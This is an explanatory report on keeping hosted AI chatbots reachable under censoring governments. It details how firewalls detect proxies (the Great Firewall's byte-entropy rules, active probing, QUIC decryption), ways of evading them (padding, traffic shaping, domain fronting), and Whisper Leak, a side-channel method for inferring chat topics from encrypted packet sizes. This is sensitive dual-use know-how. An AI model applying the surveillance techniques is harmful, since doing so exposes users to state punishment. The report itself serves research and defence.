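# Keeping AI services reachable under authoritarian governments: lessons from internet censorship and its circumvention

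## The path between a user and a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on servers that its maker or a cloud company controls, and people use it over the internet. The user's phone or computer does little more than send a question and show the answer, while the computing happens in a data centre, often in another country. The provider is the company that offers the model to the public, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. The host is the company whose data centres or delivery network carry the service, and it is sometimes also the provider.

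The path between a user and a hosted AI model has many control points, which are places where someone can stop, alter or record the exchange. Some are under the authority of the censoring state, meaning the government that wants to keep people on its territory away from a service, and others are under that of the home state, under whose law the provider or host operates. Conflict over control points predates chatbots. China's Great Firewall has filtered foreign websites for more than two decades, and *Bridging Barriers* (Xue, Ablove and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people from twelve organisations whose circumvention tools (software that carries traffic past a block) together serve more than 100 million users a month.

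A question to a chatbot meets the control points in roughly this order:

| Control point | Whose orders count there | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or computer, app, app store | Censoring state | The app vanishes from the store; other software copies the question |
| Internet service provider | Censoring state | The connection fails or slows; a log links the user to the site |
| National border | Censoring state | Foreign traffic passes through a filter, or stops |
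| Delivery network and cloud host | Home state, and states where the data centres stand | The service goes down; the text passes through the host's machines |
| Account and payment check | Provider, under its home state's law | The provider refuses the user, or learns a name, phone number or card |
| Model and filters | Provider, and governments it obeys | The model refuses, or gives a changed answer |
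| Stored conversation | Provider, and governments with legal power over it | Staff, contractors or police read it |

### From the phone to the border

When a user in a censoring state asks a chatbot about a demonstration that the police broke up, the question is still plain text on the phone. Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended receiver can read it, protects the question once it leaves the phone, but software with enough permissions can copy it before then. Governments have tried to get such software onto phones. In 2015, South Korea made telecoms companies install a filtering app on phones they sold to people under 19, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025). China's public security ministry launched an anti-fraud app in 2021 that can read live call logs. The app is officially voluntary, but some local governments pressed residents and students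 to install it. *Censorship Chokepoints* also cites an analysis of six Chinese browsers that sent browsing data to their makers' servers with weak encryption or none, even in private mode. A question typed into a chatbot through such a browser passes through the same software. App stores are another control point because they can withdraw a chatbot's app from a single country.

The app next has to find the provider's servers. It knows them by a domain name, the readable name of a site, but networks deliver data by IP address, a number that marks a machine's place on the internet. So the phone does a domain name lookup: it asks a directory server, often one that belongs to the user's internet service provider (ISP), for the IP address that goes with the name. A government can order the ISP to return a false address or none, as Turkey did for Twitter and YouTube in March 2014. *A Survey of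 Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Research Task Force, reports that people got around the block so easily that Twitter grew more popular, until Turkish ISPs blocked the IP addresses themselves and then hijacked requests to Google's directory servers.

Censors can block an IP address because every packet of data carries the sender's and receiver's addresses unencrypted so that routers can deliver it. The method is crude, since many sites may share one address and a large service may use thousands, but it is hard to get around without sending the traffic through another machine.

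Once the phone has the right address, it sets up an encrypted web connection with the server. From then on, the ISP cannot read the question or the answer, or change either without being detected. It can still see both IP addresses, the timing and size of the traffic, and usually the server name, which the phone sends unencrypted at the start so that a machine hosting several sites can select the right one. Many censors filter on this name. The phone trusts the server because the server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. Hall and colleagues count these authorities as control points too, because a government that forces one of them to issue a false certificate may be able to place its own equipment between the phone and the server and read everything they send.

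States control the ISPs that operate in their territory through law, ownership or pressure. Indian courts and the central government have ordered ISPs to block several thousand websites, and the ISPs use different methods to do it. Instead of blocking a service, an ISP can slow the connection until people give up. ISPs can also tie traffic to a person. China has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey from the advocacy group Freedom House. Under such a rule, logged addresses can be matched to people's names, even if nobody can tell what those people asked.

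At the national border, traffic from many ISPs passes through a few international gateways, so a filter there covers all their users at once. In Kyrgyzstan, a decree required every ISP to route its international traffic through a single telecommunications company, ElKat, from August 2025. The state had nationalised ElKat the month before. The decree gave ElKat this monopoly for one year, and in August 2026 the authorities proposed extending it. Traffic that stays inside the country doesn't pass through a gateway filter, but the question in this example must cross the border to reach a foreign model.

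Users usually get past all of these network controls through an intermediary abroad. A proxy is a server that fetches content on the user's behalf. A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts the device's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which passes it on. The ISP then sees only a connection to the VPN, while the chatbot's provider sees a visitor who seems to come from the VPN's location. The VPN's operator can now monitor the user's traffic as the ISP could before, and Zhang and Sastry cite measurements in which some VPNs themselves redirected or blocked traffic. Authorities in 21 of 72 countries that Freedom House studied have tried to block VPNs or other circumvention tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*.

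### From the border to the answer

After crossing the border, a user's question usually first reaches a delivery network, a company with data centres around the world that answers each visitor from the nearest one. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of June 2026, which covers its business products and its interface for developers, names Cloudflare in this role. Cloudflare's network supports about a fifth of the world's websites. When it failed for about five and a half hours on 18 November 2025, ChatGPT went offline and Claude reportedly had trouble (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). No government ordered the outage, but it showed that a company that neither built nor runs a model can cut off everyone's access to it. If the data centre nearest the user is inside the censoring state, that state's police can also reach part of the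 path.

The delivery network passes the question to a cloud host, which rents out the computers that run the model. OpenAI lists six: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Microsoft alone may process the data in 23 countries, including Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, whereas Amazon's entry lists only the United States. Anthropic also uses several cloud companies and may send its commercial customers' traffic to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, according to its *Where are your servers located?*. Having many hosts protects a provider against a breakdown at one of them or a dispute with it, but much less against the provider's home government, because all six of OpenAI's cloud hosts are American companies.

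Before a question reaches the model, the provider checks the user's account and may itself refuse access. OpenAI rejects sign-ups from countries it does not support. It does not generally ask ChatGPT users for a phone number, but developers must verify one to get their first API key (the credential that lets other software use the model). OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* rules out internet phone numbers. The verification code normally comes by text message, which the user's mobile carrier delivers and can log. In twelve countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, it can come through WhatsApp instead.

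Some users face a stricter identity check. OpenAI occasionally requires a copy of a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic may ask for a physical photo ID and a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, which can be disclosed under valid legal process, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. This is a nuisance for most people, but a dissident has to decide whether to give a foreign company a document that ties the account to their legal name. Paying for a subscription also involves a bank or card company, which can refuse the payment and will keep a record of it.

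The model then computes a reply to the user's question using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The provider controls how the model is trained, what standing instructions it follows and which filters check its output, so it can change what the user reads without leaving any trace on the network. It may do this as its own policy or because a government insists. Zhang and Sastry cite tests in which the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were very likely to reject questions about Chinese political figures, and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused questions about Russian ones.

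The answer returns along the same path under encryption, but the provider usually keeps a copy of the conversation. OpenAI stores content on its own and its service providers' systems "in the US and around the world", and a limited number of its staff can read it. Contractors in the Philippines, the United States and Canada may review samples of business customers' content that OpenAI's software has flagged. OpenAI does examine what users write. In February 2026, it described in some detail what a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to do, including editing status reports on covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI has the same access to the prompts of the people these operations target.

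Governments can also request the stored text. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146 and requests for other account data rose from 224 to 620, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. These are small numbers for services of this size. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies. That should stop a censoring state from getting a critic's chats, as long as the company applies the rule strictly and the request is not disguised as an ordinary criminal case.

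### How a chatbot differs from a website

Most of what people know about getting around censorship comes from websites, but a chatbot is harder to keep reachable. A web page exists before anyone asks for it, and a copy works as well as the original. A chatbot has to compute each answer when the user asks, on specialised chips that even the largest providers run short of. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI had to stagger the release of its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025 because, in the words of its chief executive Sam Altman, it had "run out of GPUs". A delivery network can carry a chatbot's answers to users but cannot store them in advance, so whoever offers free access to people behind a firewall pays for every question.

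Copying the service is harder still. Volunteers can put up a mirror, a duplicate of a blocked website at a new address, within moments and at little or no cost. Zhang and Sastry add that mirrors tend not to last, because an ISP only has to add the new address to its blocklist, but volunteers can then put up another. A mirror of ChatGPT would need the model's weights, which OpenAI has not released. Without them, a volunteer can only build a proxy that passes questions to the original service, and the provider can block that proxy as it can any other customer. Volunteers can copy open-weight models, because anyone may download their weights.

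Most chatbots require an account, while news sites rarely do. The software developer Willison, in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*, noted in 2024 that OpenAI had made GPT-3.5, a weaker model, available without a login in at least some markets, with filters that blocked a wider range of topics. Chatbot operators also learn far more about their users. A newspaper's server records which article someone opened, but a chatbot's operator receives the user's own words, which may include a draft leaflet, a friend's name or a question about how to leave the country.

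Questions to a chatbot and its answers are short pieces of text, so a connection too slow for video may still carry them.

### Three kinds of loss

Things can go wrong for a user in three ways. The user may have no access, because the app is unavailable, the connection fails or the provider refuses the account. The user may reach the model but receive altered answers, with facts missing or a subject off limits. Or the service may appear to work while someone learns who asked, or what they asked, and can punish them for it. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* divides internet freedom along similar lines. It assigns 25 of 100 points to obstacles to access, 35 to limits on content and 40 to violations of user rights, which include surveillance and punishment for what people do online.

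The losses differ in how easily users notice them. Blocked users know at once, but those who read a slanted answer may have nothing to compare it with, and those whose use is exposed may find out only when they are arrested. Counts of blocked sites and VPN downloads, the easiest evidence to gather, therefore measure mainly the loss of access. Any method of keeping a chatbot reachable has to guard against all three losses, since improving access can make answers less reliable or expose the user. In Iran, after months in which most people had no internet at all, telecoms companies had by May 2026 begun to sell "Internet Pro" packages that reached the global network. They cost five times as much as ordinary service, Vesteinsson reports, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance by the authorities.

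## How firewalls detect and block circumvention tools

A foreign website or chatbot has a name and an address that anyone can look up, so a censor can block it directly. Its users then turn to proxies, and the censor has to find those too. In China this contest has run since at least 2011. Modern tools hide where traffic is going and what it contains, so the censor now relies largely on what the traffic looks like to detect them.

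### Forged answers and broken connections

Censors inspect traffic with deep packet inspection devices, which examine the contents and patterns of packets as well as their addresses. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (Xue, Huremagic and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes in-path devices from on-path ones. Traffic passes through an in-path device, so the device can drop, slow or alter packets. An on-path device receives only a copy of the traffic and cannot stop any of it, but it can send forged packets.

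A firewall can disrupt a domain name lookup just by sending forged packets. It reads the phone's query, which normally travels unencrypted, and replies with a false IP address. If the false reply arrives before the real one, the phone accepts it. Switching to a foreign DNS server, as Turkish users did in 2014, doesn't help against this method, because the query still passes the firewall on its way to that server.

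Firewalls can also use forged packets to break a connection. Most web traffic uses TCP, a protocol that lets either computer end a connection with a short reset message. When an on-path device finds a banned keyword in an unencrypted page request, or a banned server name at the start of an encrypted connection, it sends each computer forged resets that appear to come from the other. Data would keep flowing if both computers ignored the resets, but ordinary software closes the connection.

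Users often cannot tell blocking from a network fault. Censors used to show a page announcing the block, often with the logo of the company that made the blocking device. Censored Planet, a censorship observatory, recorded a decline of more than 85% in such pages over six years, as connection resets and silently dropped packets replaced them. Xue and colleagues attribute the change to encryption, which prevents devices from inserting a page into a connection, and to lawsuits over device makers' part in censorship, which made the companies more discreet.

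All of these methods need a list of unwanted names, words or addresses. A proxy gets around the list as long as its address isn't on it.

### Finding proxies by probing them

Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays, passes each user's traffic through several machines so that no single one can link the user to the site they visit. The addresses of its ordinary relays are public, so censors blocked them. Tor's developers responded with bridges, which are entry relays left off the public list. A censor then had to recognise a bridge from the traffic going to it.

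In 2012 the Great Firewall used a detail of TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, to find Tor servers. A program that opens a TLS connection first lists the encryption methods it supports, and Tor's list was unusual. The firewall picked out servers that received this list, then connected to them itself to check whether they ran Tor, a technique called active probing. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) traces active probing back to August 2011, when the firewall sent random-looking data to foreign servers that had accepted remote logins from China.

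Tor's developers and others could copy a popular browser's list of encryption methods. Shadowsocks, a proxy protocol widely used in China, instead tries to leave nothing recognisable. It encrypts every byte from the first packet on, using a password that the user and the server share, so an observer finds no header, server name or list of encryption methods. From May 2019, the Great Firewall nevertheless found Shadowsocks servers in two steps. It picked out connections whose first packet had a suspicious length and looked random, then sent the server a series of probes, including copies of messages recorded from real users. A characteristic reaction to the probes confirmed that the server was running Shadowsocks.

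The remedy was to make servers react in the same way to every message that lacked the right password. Shadowsocks and two related tools, Outline and V2Ray, adopted such defences and stayed unblocked in China from September 2020 until November 2021.

### Blocking whatever looks random

On 6 November 2021, two days before a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's central committee, users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. The firewall had begun to block these connections in real time, without probing the server first. To find out how, Wu and colleagues sent specially made packets from rented machines in Beijing to machines in San Francisco and recorded what arrived.

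One early test sent every possible byte value, each repeated 100 times. A byte is eight bits, each either 0 or 1. Of the 256 values, 40 triggered blocking, and all 40 had exactly four 1s. Encrypted data also averages about four 1s per byte, because its bits are effectively random. Another 30 values with four 1s passed, all of them codes for printable characters (English letters, digits and common punctuation).

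From many such tests the researchers worked out that the firewall had no positive description of a proxy. It let through traffic that was probably something else and blocked the remainder. The check applied to the first data packet that the user's computer sent, and any one of five exemptions was enough:

1. The packet averages 3.4 or fewer 1s per byte, or 4.6 or more. (The opening message of a Chrome TLS connection averages 1.56, because it contains many zeros.)
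2. Its first six bytes are all printable characters.
3. More than half of its bytes are printable characters.
4. It contains a run of more than 20 printable characters.
5. Its first few bytes match the start of a TLS connection or an unencrypted web request.

Chinese text did not count as printable, so it was not exempt. If a connection qualified for none of the exemptions, the firewall dropped everything the user's computer sent to that port on that server, usually for two or three minutes. The rules covered only TCP, so a Shadowsocks user might find that web pages failed to load while FaceTime calls, which use a different protocol, still worked.

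The firewall blocked only 26.3% of matching connections, apparently at random, but that was enough to make a proxy nearly useless. Loading a single web page can take more than ten connections. If each has a 73.7% chance of getting through, the chance that ten all get through is about 5%.

The firewall also applied the rules to only a small share of destinations. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million foreign addresses and found 98% unaffected. The affected addresses belonged to popular companies that rent out virtual servers, such as DigitalOcean and Linode, where anyone can set up a proxy for a few dollars a month. Cloudflare and Akamai, large content delivery networks that do not typically rent servers to individuals, were almost unaffected.

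### The arithmetic of false alarms

The researchers estimated the harm to ordinary users by testing the five rules on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, without blocking any. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them. Hardly anyone there needs a circumvention tool, so nearly all of these were probably false alarms. Many began with the same few bytes, which suggests they used obscure but legitimate protocols.

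An error rate of 0.6% sounds small, but proxies are rare, and a rare target makes even an accurate detector unreliable. Suppose that one connection in 1,000 goes to a proxy, and that a detector catches 90% of proxy connections while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million connections it flags 900 that go to proxies and 9,990 that do not. Only about one flag in twelve is correct. In general, if *p* is the share of proxy connections, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

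*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is much smaller than *f*, the false alarms dominate, however good *d* is. The censor can try to lower *f* with better rules, or it can raise *p* by looking only where proxies are common. Suppose that 20,000 of the million connections go to companies that rent out servers, and that 900 of the 1,000 proxy connections are among them. The same detector then performs very differently:

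| | All traffic | Rented servers only |
|---|---|---|
| Connections checked | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Proxy connections among them | 1,000 | 900 |
| Proxy connections flagged (90%) | 900 | 810 |
| Ordinary connections flagged (1%) | 9,990 | 191 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 81% |

By applying the rules only to certain address ranges, the censor misses the 100 proxy connections that go elsewhere but reduces its false alarms by 98%. Wu and colleagues think this is why the Great Firewall limited the rules in this way. Blocking only a quarter of the matching connections further reduces the number of legitimate connections blocked, but it does not change the share of flagged connections that are actually proxies.

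Because the rules were crude, developers quickly found ways around them. The simplest was to begin each connection with a few printable characters or the opening bytes of TLS. Wu and colleagues shared this with a group of developers on 13 January 2022, and three tools offered it by the next day. A more durable method adds 1s or 0s to each packet until the proportion of 1s leaves the blocked range, then shuffles all the bits in an order that only the user and the server can reconstruct. This makes packets at most about 17.6% larger. The fixes also worked in Iran, where a service that had been completely blocked reached 850,000 daily users after adopting Outline's version.

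According to later slides by Wu and colleagues, the firewall stopped this form of blocking on 15 March 2023, two days after the parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president ended. By then many users were moving to tools that run inside TLS, and the firewall had started to block those tools in October 2022.

### Russia's boxes near the user

Russia used to let each ISP decide how to enforce the state communications agency's blocklist. After a 2019 law, the country moved to filtering boxes known as TSPU, which are installed in the ISPs' networks but controlled centrally. By 2021 the state could enforce the same rules nationwide and experiment with blocking circumvention tools, as Xue and colleagues describe in *Bridging Barriers*.

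The filtering boxes are close to the people whose traffic they filter. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) cites measurements in which 70% of the endpoints behind a box were at most two network steps from it. A box this close can also inspect traffic that never leaves the country, which a filter at the border misses. But this placement requires a great many boxes, and the state must keep them all updated and able to handle the traffic.

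Other governments can buy much of this technology. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall, has exported inspection products to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Its leaked source code shows that these products identify circumvention tools by packet sizes and directions. Devices from different makers vary in how they interpret unusual traffic. The 2025 study of inspection devices by Xue and colleagues cites evidence that at least 86% of the tricks that defeat one device fail against another. A tool that works in Russia may therefore need changes before it works in Pakistan.

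### Newer targets

QUIC, a newer protocol that many browsers and websites use in place of TCP, encrypts even its first packet, but this gives little protection from filtering by server name. Any observer can compute the key for that packet from a published constant and a number that the packet carries unencrypted. The Great Firewall began doing this on 7 April 2024. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firewall decrypts first packets on a large scale, reads the server name and checks it against a separate blocklist.

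According to a summary of the study by Lantern, a circumvention service, the firewall's blocklist held 58,207 domain names. A third of those sites did not support QUIC, which suggests that the censor adapted an older list. After a match, the firewall dropped further packets to the same destination for 180 seconds. To reduce its workload, it skipped every packet whose source port number was no higher than its destination port number. This left about 30% of UDP traffic, the type QUIC uses, to process, but still covered more than 92% of the packets that open real QUIC connections. Even so, decryption takes so much computing that the blocking became less effective under moderate traffic. The researchers helped add countermeasures to Firefox and to all the major circumvention tools based on QUIC.

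Snowflake, a part of Tor, uses so many temporary proxies that blocking each address is futile. Volunteers run a small program, often a browser extension, that turns their connection into a proxy. A user's software contacts a central server, the broker, which assigns it a volunteer. The two computers then connect directly over WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls, and the volunteer's computer forwards the traffic to Tor.

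But the broker cannot tell a user from a censor who pretends to be one. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a censor could learn this way. For 48 days in May and June 2025, two slow clients asked the broker for proxies without using them. One client queried the larger pool, which averaged 159,700 proxies, mostly browser extensions and phone apps. It received 399,118 answers but only 13,152 different addresses, because the broker favours proxies with little load and kept offering the same ones. The other client found 8,291 addresses in a pool that averaged 2,400 high-capacity proxies at a time. It could find more addresses than the pool held on average because volunteers come and go, which also means that a list of individual addresses soon goes out of date.

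Blocking whole networks worked better. About 1% of the networks that Chen and colleagues observed contained more than 30% of the proxies. Blocking those networks would have affected none of the 100 most popular websites and 2.45% of the top million. These website counts understate the disruption, though. Most of the proxies were on home internet connections, so the block would also cut off video calls and other direct connections to households abroad. The team ended its measurements early when Iran's June 2025 shutdown sharply increased demand for Snowflake. The tool's maintainers have since begun to adopt some of the proposed defences.

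### Imitating ordinary traffic

The most popular circumvention tools now run inside TLS, so their bytes resemble those of any secure website. However, the sizes, directions and timing of their packets are still distinctive. When someone opens a secure website through such a tool, the site's own TLS handshake takes place inside the tool's encrypted connection and produces a recognisable series of packets. Replies also arrive later than they would from a normal website because they travel through the proxy.

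Adding random padding and delays does not solve this. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *obfsgen* that most tools act only when the user's browser sends something, so they can make packets larger or later but never smaller or earlier. Tor's obfs4 protocol, which can add random delays, made the timing difference worse. The *obfsgen* software instead sends packets on its own schedule. Real data waits for the next scheduled packet, and padding fills any space left.

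The timetable comes from a small generative model of about 7 million parameters, trained on 26 million connections recorded at a university over 33 days. In tests, a censor looking for known kinds of proxy traffic did little better than guessing. A censor that had the model's weights could still distinguish its traffic from ordinary traffic moderately well, and censors could plausibly get the weights because they can download any tool that is available to the public.

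*CenShaper* gives each proxy its own disguise by having it imitate one particular server's traffic for the first 20 data packets of a connection. Hussain and colleagues based this on a study of about 12 million connections at a regional American ISP, which found that each server's traffic has its own fairly stable shape. For most busy servers, 160 recorded connections were enough to capture it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a known attack that looks for one TLS connection inside another detected over 85% of the original proxy traffic and about 3% of the disguised traffic. A classifier trained on other disguises detected 8.2%, but one trained on every disguise in use detected 77%. The method therefore depends on the censor not collecting examples from most of the proxies, much as Snowflake depends on the censor not collecting most of the addresses.

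Neither system has a record of use against a real firewall. *Shaperd* (Wilson, Tian and Kamali, 2025) presented a prototype at an even earlier stage, which had been tested only on randomly generated data. It lets a user write rules for what each packet should look like, such as a minimum share of printable characters. The main advantage of such designs is that an operator can respond to a new block sooner, by replacing a traffic pattern without rewriting the whole tool.

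### Reaching a chatbot through a proxy

A chatbot is about as easy to block as a newspaper's website, because its apps and web pages depend on a few fixed domain names. A service with hundreds of millions of users cannot hand these out in secret the way Tor does with its bridges. Censors can filter by server name without blocking other sites on the same delivery network, and this works unless the user's software hides the forbidden name behind a permitted one. Blocking QUIC also matters, because a name filter for TCP alone would miss QUIC traffic. Cloudflare, which carries ChatGPT's traffic, says that QUIC makes up 30% of its total.

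Access from a country that blocks a chatbot therefore depends on a proxy staying unblocked. Chatbots need little bandwidth, so a volunteer's home connection is enough, and padding that would ruin a video call is tolerable. Choosing a proxy is harder. Rented servers are cheap and fast, but the Great Firewall concentrated its rules against random-looking traffic on them. Most of Snowflake's volunteers are on other networks, but their traffic reaches the chatbot through Tor, and the chatbot's provider may block Tor's addresses.

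### Inferring the topic of an encrypted chat

A censor may also leave a chatbot unblocked and try to learn what people ask it. Most chatbots send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length, so packet sizes reveal roughly how long each token is. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%. Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its own AI services.

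In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer such as an ISP could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 models from different providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens at once.

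The two researchers then projected these results onto a network where one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, they estimated that a censor could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft's announcement of the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), warned that governments could target topics such as protests, elections and journalism.

That projection is much weaker than the classification result, for the same reason that a 1% error rate defeats a proxy detector. If the test set held a fifth of the unrelated questions, a single false alarm would lower the estimated share of correct alarms from 100% to about 2% when the censor finds a tenth of its targets. Several models in the study have almost exactly that 2% figure. An experiment of this size cannot show that a censor could reliably search a whole country's chats, and McDonald and Bar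 Or advise a conservative reading. The attack is more useful against people the police already suspect, because sensitive questions are more common among them and the police can combine evidence from many conversations. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported in November 2025 that there was no sign anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

The two researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI added defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI now adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, and Microsoft and Mistral do much the same. Other providers declined to act or never replied. On one model hosted by Microsoft, the padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers this enough to remove the practical risk. That is plausible for a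 search of the whole population, which a few more false alarms would make useless, but a score of 92.9% is less reassuring for someone under individual surveillance. Sending tokens in groups of five or inserting dummy packets had similarly modest effects on the most resistant model, and dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Later work confirms that the leak comes from how language models send their answers and is not limited to a few companies' products. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open-weight models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy from packet sizes, directions and timing alone. It also sorted questions into six broad types, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. The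 team ran the models on its own server without the padding that commercial providers have added, so the study does not test that defence.

Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider that has added padding, to receive answers all at once where the service allows it, and to use a VPN. A VPN hides the destination and mixes the chat with the device's other traffic. But an ordinary VPN does not disguise the packet timing of a long answer, and neither does *CenShaper* after its first 20 data packets. A tool that sets its own packet timing throughout the connection, as *obfsgen* does, could in principle hide the chatbot's timing as well as the use of a proxy.

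## Hiding inside services a government does not want to block

A proxy can also survive where the censor can see it, if its operator puts it on servers that the country's economy needs. If the censor cannot tell the proxy's traffic from the other traffic on those servers, it must block both or neither. Blocking both would cause collateral damage, the loss of traffic the government wants to keep. Activists call the access that survives for this reason collateral freedom.

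The concept dates from *Collateral Freedom* (2013), by Robinson, Yu and An, a survey of 1,175 people in China who already used circumvention tools. According to *Collateral Freedom in China*, a summary from CITP, a research centre at Princeton University, the tools that served them best worked in very different ways, but blocking any of them would have been too damaging for the censors. The survey could show which tools worked, but the censors' reason for sparing them was inferred.

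China's brief block of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, supports that inference. GitHub encrypts all its traffic, so a censor cannot block a single page on it. China once blocked the whole site but gave up within two days, after Chinese programmers objected, according to Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015). GreatFire, a group that opposes Chinese censorship, used GitHub and Amazon's cloud to make banned sites available again. ChinaFile reported early doubts about the strategy, because users still had to learn the new addresses and China might pressure Amazon.

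### Domain fronting

A censor that filters by server name can still pick out a forbidden site on a shared host. Domain fronting hides that name. Fifield, Lan and colleagues, in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*, described the method in 2015 and reported on its use in three circumvention tools. A web request normally carries the site's name in three places: the domain name lookup, the unencrypted server name, and the Host header, a line inside the encrypted request that tells a shared server which customer's site to return. Domain fronting puts different names in them:

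1. The user's software looks up a permitted site on a large delivery network.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to the network and gives the permitted site's name again. The censor can read the name in both of these steps.
3. Inside the encryption, it writes the forbidden site's name in the Host header.
4. The network's server decrypts the request, reads the header and forwards the request to the forbidden site, usually a proxy.
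5. The answer comes back over the same connection.

The permitted site takes no part in this and receives none of the traffic. The proxy's operator pays for the traffic, because a delivery network forwards requests only to its own customers. In 2015, most networks charged between 10 and 20 cents per gigabyte.

Tor's version, called meek, cuts the user's traffic into web requests of up to 64 kilobytes and waits for each answer before it sends the next. A web server cannot start an exchange, so meek also sends empty requests, up to ten a second, to ask whether anything has arrived. All this waiting made a large download take about three times as long as through Tor alone. The average number of people connected at once nevertheless rose from almost none in October 2014 to nearly 4,000 in May 2015. Fifield and colleagues published the bills:

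| Host | Traffic, April 2015 | Cost, April 2015 | Cost since early 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google App Engine | 6,304 GB | $886 | $3,292 |
| Amazon CloudFront | 3,231 GB | $785 | $3,793 |
| Microsoft Azure (estimated) | 1,982 GB | $210 | $565 |

The April bills work out to about 16 cents per gigabyte. That gets expensive for video but hardly matters for a chatbot. If a question and its answer take 50 kilobytes, a gigabyte covers 20,000 exchanges, and hiding each one costs less than a thousandth of a cent.

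Other tools used fronting on a larger scale. Psiphon added it after a censor blocked many of its servers' addresses in February 2014. Lantern's fronted traffic grew from 1 to 100 megabytes per second in two months. But a censor could still block the whole host if it was willing to lose the host's other services. In June 2014, China blocked every Google service, which disabled the fronting tool GoAgent. A 2013 survey of Chinese users had found GoAgent to be the most popular circumvention tool. Fifield and colleagues could not tell whether GoAgent was the target.

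### Pressure on the hosts

In March 2015, someone tried to make hosting GreatFire too expensive. A flood of requests hit the servers that GreatFire rented from Amazon, and ten days later a similar flood hit its pages on GitHub. Citizen Lab traced both to a tool it named the Great Cannon, which intercepted requests entering China for advertising and statistics scripts from Baidu, a Chinese search company. Browsers outside China sent these requests when they loaded pages that used the scripts. The Great Cannon let about 98% of the requests pass. It dropped the rest and sent back a malicious script that made the visitor's browser repeatedly request pages from GreatFire or GitHub. In a sample of GreatFire's logs, two-thirds of the addresses were in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and 18 of the 16.6 million requests came from mainland China.

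Citizen Lab attributed the tool to the Chinese government. It found the Great Cannon at the same points as the Great Firewall in two ISPs' networks, and packets from both systems had the same unusual numbering. The motive is less certain, but Citizen Lab suggested that the attack was partly a warning to other organisations about the consequences of such hosting. Fifield and colleagues note that GreatFire's bandwidth charges came to tens of thousands of dollars. The attack left Chinese programmers with access to GitHub and shifted the harm a block would have done inside China to GreatFire and its hosts.

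Cloudflare stopped allowing fronting around the same time. After an interview for a *Wall Street Journal* article that described the technique, the company began checking that the visible name matched the hidden one.

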